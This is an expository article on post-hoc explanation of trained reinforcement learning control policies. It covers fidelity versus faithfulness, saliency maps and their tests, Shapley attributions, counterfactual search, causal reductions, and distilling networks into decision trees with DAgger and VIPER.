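# Explaining trained control policies after the fact, and how far the explanations can be trusted

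## What does it mean to explain a trained policy after the fact?

A control policy is a rule that turns what a system observes into what it does next. A thermostat's policy can be stated in one sentence. The policies that play Go, drive simulated cars or move robot arms are often neural networks, which are functions with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers (weights). Such a network can perform very well even though nobody, not even its makers, can say how it arrives at an action. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to explain how these networks choose actions. Many of their methods are applied after training has finished, so the explanations are called post hoc.

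### Cart-pole and the basic vocabulary

Cart-pole is the usual small example. A pole stands on a hinge on top of a cart, and the task is to keep it upright by pushing the cart left or right. In the version that *Cart Pole* documents, from the Gymnasium library of test environments, the policy receives the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity at each step. These four numbers make up the *state*. When the inputs show only part of the situation, as a camera image does, researchers call them an *observation* instead. The *action* is a push of fixed force to the left or right. Each step earns a reward of 1, and the episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees from the vertical, when the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. The *return* is the total reward over an episode. In cart-pole it equals the number of steps the episode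 lasts, so the maximum is 500.

Two further quantities come up constantly. The *value function* V(s) gives the return to expect from state s onward if the policy chooses every action. The *Q-function* Q(s, a) gives the return to expect if the next action is a and the policy chooses everything after that. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

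Q(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting from state s with action a,

where E is the average over what may happen, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When the pole is falling to the right, Q for a push to the right can be far higher than Q for a push to the left. When the pole stands almost straight the two are nearly equal and the choice hardly matters. Some explanation methods use that gap to pick out the decisions worth explaining.

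In reinforcement learning, the network improves by trial and error. One family of algorithms trains it to predict Q-values by comparing each prediction with the reward received plus the best prediction for the next state. The policy then takes the action with the highest Q-value. Another family adjusts the policy's weights directly, so that actions that led to better returns than expected become more probable. Imitation learning needs no reward, because the algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match a demonstrator's recorded actions.

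In each case the training signal depends only on the network's outputs and their consequences. It doesn't require the network to represent the pole's angle in one place, or to have a part that stands for "falling". A modest cart-pole network with two hidden layers of 64 units has 4,610 weights. Anyone can print them to full precision, but none is labelled with what it does. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that this is odd by the standards of other sciences, because the investigator knows all of the network's arithmetic and can repeat every experiment exactly, but still doesn't know the algorithm.

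### Kinds of explanation

Designers can avoid the problem by making the policy readable from the start, such as by writing it as a short decision tree or a small program. Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, reserve "interpretability" for this built-in property and use "explainability" for an operation on a finished model. However, *Post-Hoc Approaches to Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a short overview that grew out of thesis work, uses "interpretability" for post-hoc methods, which it defines as explaining a model's behaviour without altering the model to make explanation easier.

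The two kinds meet in the *surrogate*, a simple model trained to imitate the network. A surrogate tree is readable in itself, but as an account of the network it is a post-hoc explanation and may be wrong. (Whether to deploy the tree and throw the network away is a separate dispute.)

Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A *local* explanation covers one decision, such as why the policy pushed left at a given moment, while a *global* explanation covers the whole policy. Recent surveys use finer categories, but they do not agree on them. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they explain the policy, a sequence of steps, or a single action. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) sorts by where the explanation locates the cause: in features of the input, critical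 moments of an episode, the training data, or the model itself. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) pooled three such taxonomies and counted 192 papers on whole policies and 105 on single actions, but only 17 on the learning process, 11 on trajectories and 3 on the agent's objective. Work on the network's internals does not fit neatly into these schemes. Cheng and colleagues list mechanistic methods mainly as future work, though the thesis overview already gives concepts and mechanisms their own headings, alongside input attribution and instructive examples.

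### Outputs, computation and task

These divisions leave open what an explanation has to match to be correct. It could be the policy's outputs, the computation that produces them, or the task itself, meaning how the world works and what success in it requires. An explanation can be right about one of these and wrong about another, as a made-up variant of cart-pole can show.

Suppose an engineer adds a fifth input, a lamp that is lit when the pole is tipping to the right and dark when it is tipping to the left. Suppose also that training produces a network whose output depends only on the lamp, so that it pushes the cart right when the lamp is lit and left when it is dark. The pole stays up. An observer watches a thousand episodes and proposes that the network uses the angle and angular velocity to compute which way the pole is tipping, then pushes the cart to that side.

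The observer's explanation predicts every push in every recorded state. It is also right about the task, because moving the cart under a falling pole keeps the pole up. But it is wrong about the network's computation. The network pushes right when the lamp is lit, and although this rule correctly describes the computation, it doesn't explain why the pole stays balanced. The observer's error matters when the bulb burns out, because the observer expects no change but the network pushes left at every step until the episode ends.

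Agreement with the outputs is *fidelity*. For a surrogate with discrete actions it is a plain proportion:

fidelity on D = (states in D where explanation and policy choose the same action) ÷ (states in D).

The set D is part of the definition because the observer's explanation scores 100% on ordinary episodes, but on episodes with a dead bulb it is right only while the pole tips left. Agreement with the computation is called *faithfulness*, and the percentage of matching actions does not measure it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the same distinction, calling agreement in actions "behavioural" faithfulness and agreement with the computation "explanatory" faithfulness. For explanatory faithfulness, they require the explanation's intermediate steps to match the network's activations, layer by layer, over a stated distribution of inputs. Most methods for explaining policies do not attempt to meet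 this demanding standard. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), an earlier paper on language models, is more practical. It treats faithfulness as a matter of degree and calls for assessing it separately from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to a person.

Authors use "fidelity" and "faithfulness" in different ways, so a reader has to check how each author defines them. Cheng and colleagues treat "fidelity and faithfulness" as a single metric. The usual test they describe is to remove the features or time steps that an explanation marks as critical and measure how far the agent's performance falls. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that different measures, all called faithfulness, can rank the same two explanations in opposite order.

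The task needs separate treatment because a good policy and a faithful explanation of it do not together establish a truth about the world. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) makes this argument for scientific models, and it carries over to control. Reliability compares the model's outputs with outcomes. Faithfulness compares the explanation with the model. The lamp network meets both standards as long as the bulb works. Neither comparison examines the structure of the phenomenon, so even a perfect result on both cannot show whether the explanation is true of the phenomenon. Only outside evidence, from theory or from experiments on the phenomenon itself, can settle that.

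### Reading activations and changing them

Four techniques for looking inside a network recur throughout this field. All of them deal with *activations*, the numbers that the network's units produce for a given input.

- A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to read a concept such as "the cart is left of centre" from the activations. Researchers keep it small so that its success reflects what the activations contain and not the probe's own ingenuity.
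- An *ablation* removes or zeroes part of the network, to see what the policy does without it.
- *Activation patching* copies activations from one run into another. With the pole tipping left, one inserts the values that a few units had when it was tipping right, and checks whether the push changes.
- *Steering* changes activations or weights in order to push behaviour in a chosen direction, commonly by adding a fixed vector to the activations at each step.

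A probe finds a correlation, while the other techniques are *interventions*, which change something and record what follows. Suppose one hidden unit in the lamp network carries the cart's position, but the weights from that unit to the output are all zero. A probe will read the position from the unit almost perfectly, yet zeroing the unit changes no action in any state because the policy doesn't use it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes to generate hypotheses, which interventions must then confirm. A correlation can also come from a common cause. A second unit might be active whenever the lamp is on, and so predict every push to the right, while the signal that produces the push travels by another route. No amount of observation alone can show whether the unit causes the push, but one can test this by setting the unit by hand while leaving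 the lamp unchanged.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts interpretability claims by their place on computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. The lowest rung covers whether A goes along with B, the next whether changing A changes B, and the highest whether changing A would have changed B for a particular input. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the rung above. A successful probe shows only that a concept can be decoded from a layer. A successful ablation shows that the ablated part affects behaviour under the conditions of the test, but not that the researcher has found *the* mechanism, since more than one account may fit the same results.

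Interventions also rest on assumptions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) calls activation patching the "gold standard" for attributing causes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists assumptions behind a patching result: that the patched components account for every causal pathway, that the patch does not activate a dormant parallel circuit, and that the measured quantity reflects the property of interest. It argues that published studies often leave these assumptions unstated.

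Editing the input raises a similar worry, because the edited state may be impossible. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) proposes counting tests on impossible states as inconclusive. In cart-pole, the observation can represent a pole angle of 20 degrees, but every episode ends at 12. A trained policy has never had to act at 20 degrees, so its output there is little evidence of how it balances. Lighting the lamp while the pole tips left is a fairer test, because a faulty switch could produce that combination even though it never occurred in training.

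### Stating which part an explanation covers

Qing and colleagues observe that existing methods make only parts of the reinforcement learning process explainable, because explaining the whole is currently too difficult. A partial explanation is fine as long as its limits are given. Otherwise, readers will apply it to states that nobody examined.

*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) maps exactly where a policy's decision holds in a small environment. Starting from one decision, the method queries the policy in neighbouring states, each differing from the last by one unit of one variable, until it has mapped the whole connected region in which the action stays the same. It also reports the smallest change that flips the action. In a taxi game, a fully trained policy chose to pick up a passenger standing at the taxi's location, and this choice held in only 3 states, which differed only in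 the destination. A small region is appropriate here because a pickup is legal in few situations. The same policy's decision to drive south in another situation held across 125 states. Halfway through training, the policy had chosen to drive north in that second situation, away from the passenger, and the region contained a single state. These results have perfect fidelity within the region because they consist of the policy's own outputs. However, they don't show how the policy computes its actions, and the search requires states made of a few discrete variables, unlike camera images.

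Sometimes the right thing to explain is a *behaviour*, rather than a single decision or the whole policy. A behaviour is a tendency that recurs across episodes and is confined to certain states or kinds of action. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music recommender that works well, except that it answers 10% of requests with the same song. Each choice of the song is unremarkable on its own, and an account of the whole policy would make the fault hard to find among everything that works. Rachum and colleagues define a behaviour as a number computed from the policy's action probabilities, so the investigator has to say in advance which states count.

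### Why control is harder than classification

In control, each action helps determine the next input, whereas a program that labels photographs can mislabel one without affecting the next. A push changes the cart's velocity, then its position and the pole's angle, and the policy must respond to whatever state results. A surrogate may therefore pass a test on states that the network visited and still behave differently when it controls the system itself. Its first deviation from the network leads to a slightly different state, where another deviation may be more likely, and within a few dozen steps the system can reach states that the test never covered.

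Even without this drift, the errors add up. If a surrogate agrees with the network on 99% of states and the disagreements are independent, the chance that the two agree at every step of a 500-step episode is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, about 0.7%. In cart-pole, the next push can correct most single mistakes, but in a task with a cliff edge, one wrong move can be irreversible.

Explanations that do not copy the policy also depend on which states were visited. Some methods identify the critical moments of an episode by fitting a model to trajectories collected beforehand. Cheng and colleagues note that the fidelity of these methods depends on the quality of those trajectories, which limits what the methods can establish about "unseen states". Running the surrogate and comparing returns does not solve this problem, because many different policies balance the pole for 500 steps. A surrogate can match the network's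 perfect score while choosing a different push in a large share of the states it meets.

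## What do heatmaps and altered situations show about a decision?

An investigator can't tell from the return what a policy's actions depend on, but can find out by changing part of the input and checking whether the output changes. A *saliency map* is a heatmap showing the results of this test, or a similar one, for every part of the input. Other methods change the situation itself, for example by moving an object, to find the point where the policy picks a different action.

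### How saliency maps are computed

The heatmaps that need the least computation use gradients. For an input x and an output f(x), such as the score a policy gives to "push right", the saliency of input i is |∂f/∂xᵢ|, which measures how fast the output changes when that input changes and the others stay fixed. If a cart-pole policy scored a push to the right as 0.2 × position + 3 × angle + 1 × angular velocity, the saliencies would be 0.2, 3 and 1 in every state. In a neural network they differ from state to state, but software can compute all of them in a single backward pass. But a gradient describes only very small changes. If the output is flat around the current state and changes sharply a little further away, the gradient is zero even for an input that decides the action.

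Gradient maps of images also tend to be hard to read. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blame this on the direction of the gradient, which usually leads to pictures that could never occur in the game. They replaced the tiny change with a visible one, a local blur. For a frame I and a pixel (i, j), the blurred frame is

Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M.

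Here A is a blurred copy of the whole frame, M is a mask with its peak at (i, j) that fades to 0 over several pixels, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The result is the original frame with one smudge. The saliency of the spot is

S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²,

where I′ is the smudged frame and π stands for the raw action scores, before the network turns them into probabilities. The procedure is to smudge one spot, run the network, record how far the scores moved, and go on to the next spot. Greydanus and colleagues did this at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 runs for an 80 × 80 frame. They made a second map in the same way from the network's value estimate. Their networks had a memory of earlier frames, but they smudged only the current one.

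Object saliency works on things instead of pixels. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, locate each object in the frame by matching it against stored images, paint over it with the background colour, and compute

w = Q(s, a) − Q(s without the object, a).

A positive w means that an object's presence raises the predicted return, as with a pellet in *Ms. Pac-Man*, and a negative w means that it lowers the return, as with a ghost. Gradient magnitudes and squared differences do not show whether an effect is positive or negative.

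### Dividing a decision with Shapley values

Changing one input at a time can miss inputs that back each other up. If either of two lit lamps is enough to trigger a push, switching off one of them changes nothing, and both appear irrelevant. Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, avoid this by testing each input in every combination with the others. The share of input j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ f(S with j) − f(S) ],

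summed over every set S of inputs that leaves out j. There are n inputs in total, and f(S) is the policy's average output when the inputs in S keep their actual values and background data supply the rest. The factorials make φⱼ the average effect of revealing input j, taken over all the orders in which one could reveal the inputs. The shares add up to the difference between the policy's output in this state and its average output.

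The result depends on how the investigator fills in the missing inputs. A simplified version of the lamp network has two inputs, the lamp and the direction in which the pole is tipping. A push to the right counts as 1 and a push to the left as 0, and each is assumed to occur half the time, so the average output is 0.5. In the decision to be explained, the pole tips right, the lamp is lit and the network pushes right. If the missing values are drawn independently, the lamp gets the whole difference of 0.5 and the tipping direction gets 0, which matches the network's computation. However, this method feeds the network combinations that never occur while the bulb works. If the missing values have to be consistent with the known ones, the tipping direction determines whether the lamp is lit, and each input gets 0.25. This method uses only realistic combinations, but it gives half the credit to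 an input that the network ignores.

The investigator must also choose which quantity to divide among the inputs, because which input is most important depends on that choice. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) argue that earlier uses of Shapley values in reinforcement learning were incorrect or incomplete, and that researchers had overlooked the need to explain the agent's performance. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) separates explanations of behaviour, outcomes and predictions. In cart-pole, the cart's position may barely affect the next push but strongly affect the return, because a cart near the edge is close to ending the episode.

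### A test of what people read into the maps

Greydanus and colleagues ran a test that closely resembles the lamp and has a known answer. They trained networks to imitate an expert player and added a row of "hint pixels" at the top of the screen. The pixels encoded the expert's next move for some networks and held random values for the control networks. Nobody could tell the two kinds of network apart by watching them play, but in all three games the heatmaps clearly showed the hint pixels as salient only for the networks given real hints. A heatmap can therefore locate an influential region, at least when that region is separate from everything else on the screen.

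Researchers usually want to infer an agent's strategy from a heatmap. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, good agents often open a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. Greydanus and colleagues saw one end of the wall light up in the value map and stay lit for about 70 frames, and inferred that the agent enters a "tunneling mode". In Pong, they saw that the ball was hardly salient while the agent lined up its winning shot. They took this as evidence that the agent had memorised a sequence of moves that works against one predictable opponent, but they did not test this by changing the opponent.

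Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed how often researchers use saliency maps to draw conclusions about an agent's behaviour. Among 90 papers that cited the main saliency methods, they found 11 that made such claims, 46 in total. All 46 treated salience as a sign of what the agent focuses on. Forty went on to explain the behaviour, and only 3 came with more direct experimental evidence. One claim, about a racing game, was that near its target "the agent celebrates in advance". It is hard to think of an observation that would refute this. Testing a claim can be simple, as one of the three tested cases shows. The maps suggested that a *Ms. Pac-Man* agent had memorised its route, so the researchers placed an extra pellet right next to that route, and the agent went past without eating it.

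Atrey and colleagues then tested three interpretations themselves. Their main point is that blurring a frame and changing the game are different interventions. The game program keeps a state, meaning the position of every brick, ball and enemy, and draws the pixels from it. The network receives only the pixels. Blurring happens after the program draws the frame, so no game state corresponds to the blurred frame, and the network's training included no such frames. When the network's scores change, the cause may be the missing information or the unfamiliar image. A blur also cannot test a concept. Blurring a gap in the wall shows that those pixels matter, but not that the network would treat a gap elsewhere the same way. Testing that requires moving the bricks in the game state and letting the program redraw the frame. Atrey and colleagues used ToyBox, a rewritten set of Atari games that allows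 such edits, and trained one agent each for Breakout and Amidar.

If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels and aim at them, a tunnel through the bricks should stay salient wherever it is. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the whole brick pattern sideways, the tunnel's salience weakened as it moved left and strengthened as it moved right. When they mirrored the wall, with or without the ball and paddle, the salience pattern did not carry over to the new tunnel. Much of the salience therefore depended on the tunnel's position on the screen, so the heatmap does not establish that the agent has a general concept of a tunnel. The agent may still aim at tunnels, because the experiment measured salience and not where the ball went.

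In Amidar, the player moves along a grid of passages while avoiding enemies, and the score shown on the screen was often as salient as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues changed only the displayed score. They reset it to zero at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. Performance fell by different amounts, usually because the agent died early, so the score does influence play, as the heatmap suggested. But the score's salience followed nearly the same course as in an unaltered game. With object saliency, the correlations between the change in reward and the change in salience were 0.041 to 0.274, and even the highest accounts for less than 8% of the variance. The paper's text calls all but one of these correlations insignificant, but the p-values in its appendix make three of the four significant. With so many time steps, even a weak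 correlation can be significant, so the size of the correlations matters more here. The heatmap's intensity gave almost no indication of how much a false score would reduce performance.

Over 1,000 recorded frames, object saliency had no consistent relation to an enemy's distance from the player, and moving the enemies nearer or farther had almost no effect on it. To the eye, though, nearby enemies had seemed more salient, which suggested that the agent watches for collisions. With the blur method, salience did fall with distance for all five enemies in the recorded frames, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, only one of the five still showed a detectable relation, and it was weak. Something else that changes with distance in normal play may have produced the pattern in the recorded frames.

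Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are a tool for exploring, not explaining. They recommend that each hypothesis state that a certain concept is salient, that the agent has therefore learned a certain representation, and that this representation produces a certain behaviour. Each part can then be tested and found false. Their study covered only two games and one training algorithm, so it shows that a convincing reading of a heatmap can be wrong, but not how often this happens.

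### More specific maps, and tests of the maps themselves

Some heatmaps mislead because they score changes that aren't specific to the chosen move. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives a chess example in which the program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap a rook and a queen. White's own queen takes no part in the tactic, but removing it makes every move worse, so both the blur method's value score and object saliency mark it as important. Removing a certain black pawn makes a different bishop move more attractive, so a score based on the whole policy marks the pawn too.

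Their method, SARFA, combines two quantities. It first turns the Q-values into shares that add up to 1, using the softmax function, and measures Δp, the drop in the chosen action's share when a feature is removed. If losing the queen lowers the Q-value of every move by 3, object saliency gives the queen a score of 3, whereas the shares stay the same and Δp is 0. SARFA then measures how far the remaining actions shift relative to one another, as a divergence D, and converts this into K = 1 ÷ (1 + D). The final score is the harmonic mean

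S = 2KΔp ÷ (K + Δp),

which is high only if removing the feature hurts the chosen action and leaves the balance among the others alone. The pawn gets a low score because K is low.

Puri and colleagues evaluated SARFA by asking three strong players to mark the pieces that mattered in each of 100 chess puzzles. SARFA matched the players' majority verdict better than the two older methods did. The players judged the positions without access to the program's workings, so this result shows that SARFA picks out the pieces that make a move good, but doesn't show that the program's calculation depended on them.

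*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compared maps with the network itself, testing five methods on agents for four Atari games with 1,000 states from each. One test was a *sanity check*, which replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. A map that shows what the network learned should change drastically. The blur method of Greydanus and colleagues depended only weakly on the weights of the output layer, compared with a very similar method that covers patches of the image, and the paper proposes a modification to fix this. LIME, a popular general-purpose method that works on segments of the image, produced maps whose outlines stayed much the same as the weights became random.

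Passing a sanity check is a minimal requirement, so Huber and colleagues also used an *insertion test*. It starts with a frame completely hidden under black or random pixels, uncovers about 1.2% of the frame at a time in the map's order of importance, and records how quickly the network's score for its original action recovers. A method's performance differed considerably depending on whether they measured the worth of the whole situation or the advantage of the chosen action over the alternatives. A map can therefore explain well why the network rates a position highly but poorly why it moves left. The insertion test is itself imperfect, because half-hidden frames are as unlike normal game frames as blurred ones are. Huber and colleagues had also tuned the methods' settings on this test, so high scores on it are not independent confirmation.

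More recent work measures salience and compares it across agents. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes earlier use of the maps as mainly exploratory and tracks them quantitatively over training. It cites a 2021 analysis in which the salient regions of Atari agents became more like the regions human players look at as the agents improved. Such trends don't depend on how someone interprets a single picture. But resemblance to human gaze is again a comparison with people, and the trends still measure only sensitivity to blurring.

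### The compressed-air controller

Some policies have inputs that engineers can name, so explaining these policies doesn't require translating pixels into concepts. In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy in simulation to run the air compressors of a tool factory. Its inputs are the tank pressure, forecasts of demand at 5-second steps, and the current level of each compressor. On a representative day of factory data, the policy used about 4% less energy than the installed controller.

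The researchers examined the policy in three ways. First, they varied the demand forecast from zero to far beyond capacity at several fixed pressures. At lower pressures, the policy set air output higher as forecast demand rose, in steps that look like extra compressors switching on. They then averaged gradients over 800 randomly generated states and computed Shapley values for 120 states against a background of 1,024. Pressure ranked first by both measures, usually followed by the nearest forecast. The exception was the set-up with three compressors and three forecasts, where the level of compressor 1 ranked above the nearest forecast by Shapley values but not by gradients.

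Bezold and colleagues also computed Shapley values for an agent in the same set-up after only five training iterations. This time, the level of compressor 1 ranked first, above pressure and all the forecasts. They describe this early ranking as incorrect and conclude that attributions are informative only once a policy is reasonably competent.

The comparison works like a mild form of the sanity check. The same method gave a different ranking when the weights were different, so the competent agent's ranking is not merely a product of the method or the test states. But nothing in the comparison shows that the early ranking is wrong about the early network. A barely trained policy may well respond most to compressor 1, in which case the attribution accurately describes a bad policy. Calling it incorrect means judging the explanation by how the plant should be run. By that standard, an attribution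 method that always ranked pressure first would look excellent whatever the network did. Bezold and colleagues also offer this single comparison, made in a single set-up, only as an illustration.

Bezold and colleagues leave open why the compressor levels scored low. Part of the reason may be that the Shapley values divide the *sum* of the policy's outputs for all compressors among the inputs. If the level of compressor 1 makes the policy shift work from one machine to another, the two changes cancel in the sum and the input appears unimportant.

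### Searching for the smallest change that flips an action

An attribution gives each input a number but does not show what would have to change for the policy to act differently. STACHE, Elashkin and Grumberg's method for mapping the region in which a decision holds, finds those changes. The user first describes the state as a list of variables. The distance between two states is the sum of the differences in the numerical variables, plus 1 for every categorical variable that differs. Moving the taxi two cells adds 2 to the distance, and giving the passenger any other location adds 1. A breadth-first search checks the nearest states first, so the first states it finds with a different action, called *counterfactuals*, show the smallest changes that flip the decision.

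The trained taxi policy picked up the passenger, but moving the taxi by one cell or putting the passenger elsewhere was enough to make it drive instead, as the rules of the game require. In the original state, the untrained policy drove north into a wall, and it did the same across a region of 9 states that looked unrelated. In a second environment, an agent must reach a goal in an empty grid. One of its decisions to move forward held in 16 states that formed a corridor towards the goal. Another held in only 2, so almost any change of position or direction made the agent turn instead.

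Elashkin and Grumberg interpret the small region as precision in the taxi's case and as brittleness in the grid's. Both interpretations are sensible, but they require knowing more than the region's size, namely that a pickup is legal in only one place, whereas moving forward should work in many. The region's shape also depends on the variables and the distance that the user chose. The region can include states that no episode would reach, since only 404 of the taxi game's 500 states can occur.

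The search would show that the lamp network relies on the lamp, because changing only the lamp would reverse the push. But if two taxi networks choose the same action in every state, STACHE returns the same regions and counterfactuals for both. It therefore could not distinguish a network that stores a separate answer for each of the 500 states from one that works out the direction to the passenger and follows it.

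### Disturbing the actions instead of the inputs

Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, ask why a policy succeeds or fails over a whole episode. They add a small random shift to every action before it is carried out, and record the resulting states, actions and return. From many such episodes they learn a causal model with two variables, a cause Z and the return Y. One learned function condenses the states and actions of an episode into Z, and another converts the shifts into a change in Z. They train the model for consistency, meaning that disturbing the real system and then summarising it should give the same distribution of Z and Y as summarising first and then disturbing the summary. They build Z as a sum of bump-shaped functions, one group for each variable and time step, so that a plot shows which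 values at which times go with high or low returns.

Researchers applied the method to policies that swing a pendulum upright. One policy's plots showed better returns on clockwise swings from the lower right than on counterclockwise swings from the lower left. A direct comparison of the two starting positions confirmed the difference. The task is mirror-symmetric and the starting angle is random, so the asymmetry must come from the policy. A second policy often let the pendulum tip over at the top, and the model correctly indicated that more torque in the negative direction would have prevented this. In simulated table tennis, returns were lower when the robot arm swung forward too early, and when the ball bounced close to the net or travelled towards the outer edge of the table. The positions of 400 missed balls fitted this pattern.

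Kekić and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, such a summary is unique except for rescaling and shifting Z. These conditions include additive noise and a perfect match between the full system and the summary, which a pendulum or a robot arm may not satisfy. The method found the exact solution in tests on ten artificial systems built to have one. The form of the answer is still fixed in advance, since everything has to pass through a single cause with a linear effect on the return.

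Even a perfect summary of this kind describes the consequences of actions, not how the network chose them. It identifies the pendulum policy's weak side, but not what in the network makes that side weak. The random shifts are applied after the network has chosen an action, so they can't show which inputs it used. Suppose there are two possible controllers for a cart-pole with a continuously adjustable push. One reads the lamp, and the other works out the tipping direction from the angle and angular velocity. As long as the lamp works and both controllers apply the same force in every state, the shifts have the same effects on both, and the method produces the same explanation for each.

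## Does a simple copy of the policy explain the policy?

Another way to get a readable account of a network is to train a simple copy of it, called a *surrogate*, and read that instead. Researchers call this *distillation* or *policy extraction*. The surrogate can be a list of if-then rules, a weighted sum of the inputs, a short program or, most often, a decision tree. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the pole's angle is above 0.02, and each route through the questions ends in an action. Every question and every action counts as one *node*.

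A heatmap covers one decision, but a copy gives an action for every state and can control the system by itself. Researchers can therefore measure both how often the copy agrees with the network and what return it achieves. These two measures often conflict.

### Learning from the copy's own mistakes

The simplest form of distillation is *behaviour cloning*, which runs the network, records its action in every state it visits, and fits the copy to these records. When the copy makes a mistake, it can drift into states the network never visited, a problem that makes control harder than classification. The records contain no examples of how to recover from the copy's mistakes, because they all come from episodes that the network controlled.

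*DAgger*, short for Dataset Aggregation, is an algorithm that Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published in 2011 to supply those examples. It works as follows:

1. Run the network and record the states it visits, with its action in each.
2. Train a copy on the records.
3. Run the copy, and look up which action the network would have chosen in every state the copy reaches.
4. Add these states and actions to the records, train a new copy on all of them, and go back to step 3.

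If a copy of a cart-pole network lets the pole lean further than the network ever did, DAgger adds the network's action at that angle to the next round of records. But the network may have had little practice at that angle either, and DAgger trains the copy to imitate the action whether it is good or bad.

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) compared DAgger with behaviour cloning on simple control tasks and simulated robots. DAgger's copies earned higher returns on both.

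### VIPER and the states that matter

DAgger counts every disagreement the same, although some choices matter far more than others. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, take this into account in an algorithm called VIPER. They define the loss of a copy π in state s as

ℓ(s, π) = V(s) − Q(s, π(s)).

V and Q are the original network's value function and Q-function. The loss is the return lost by taking the copy's action once, in this state, and letting the network choose every action afterwards. It is zero if the copy picks the network's action. Bastani and colleagues prove that the sum of these losses over each of the copy's own episodes, averaged over episodes, equals the difference between the network's return and the copy's.

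Standard software for training decision trees can't minimise this loss directly, so VIPER changes the training data instead. In every round of DAgger it draws a new training set from the records, and picks each state with a probability proportional to

V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

which is the gap between the network's action and the worst possible one. Suppose that with an upright pole the two pushes have Q-values of 400 and 399, and with a falling pole 400 and 10. The weights are then 1 and 390, so a record of the falling pole is 390 times as likely to enter the training set. The tree uses its limited number of nodes mainly on states where a mistake is expensive. After the last round, VIPER keeps the best of all the trees it has trained.

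The mathematical guarantee behind this is weaker for trees than for some other models. For the general version of the method, Bastani and colleagues prove that the copy's shortfall grows at most in proportion to the episode's length, T, as long as the copy is accurate in the critical states. DAgger's guarantee allows the shortfall to grow with T². But the proof requires a *convex* loss (one with a single valley), which decision trees don't have, so VIPER's weighting is a rule of thumb. Many networks also have no Q-function, so VIPER uses the logarithm of their action probabilities instead. The weights then depend on how much more probable one action is than another, and that difference can be large even when the choice of action matters little.

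### A corridor where agreement and return come apart

Bastani and colleagues prove with a small example that counting disagreements can favour the wrong copy. In one version, an agent starts at position 0 in a corridor that runs from −10 to 10. It can collect a reward of 33 by moving left nine times and then down, or a reward of 32.5 by reaching position 10, at the right-hand end. An episode ends when the agent collects either reward or after T = 33 steps. The expert, which stands in for the network, heads for the reward of 33.

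One copy always moves left and the other always moves right. The first agrees with the expert until position −9, where it moves left instead of down and earns no reward. The second moves away from the expert's goal at every position from 0 to 9 and agrees with the expert only at position 10, where it can only move right.

| | Share of steps that differ from the expert's | Return | Average loss per step |
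|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1/33 | 0 | 1 |
| Always right | 32/33 | 32.5 | 0.015 |
| Expert | 0 | 33 | 0 |

The fractions come from the published proof, which divides by the time limit rather than the number of moves made. Both copies leave the corridor after 11 moves, so the first disagrees with the expert on 1 of its 11 moves and the second on 10, which is just as clear a contrast.

These returns follow from the loss at each step. At position −9 the expert is about to collect 33, so the one disagreement there, a move to the left, loses all 33. The right-moving copy's first nine disagreements lose nothing, because the expert could still turn round in time to collect the 33. Its only loss is 0.5, on the move from 9 to 10.

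As a description of the expert, "always left" predicts nearly every move but not the expert's success. "Always right" gets nearly every move wrong, yet it predicts the return almost perfectly. A study of a copy therefore has to report both return and action agreement, because neither can replace the other.

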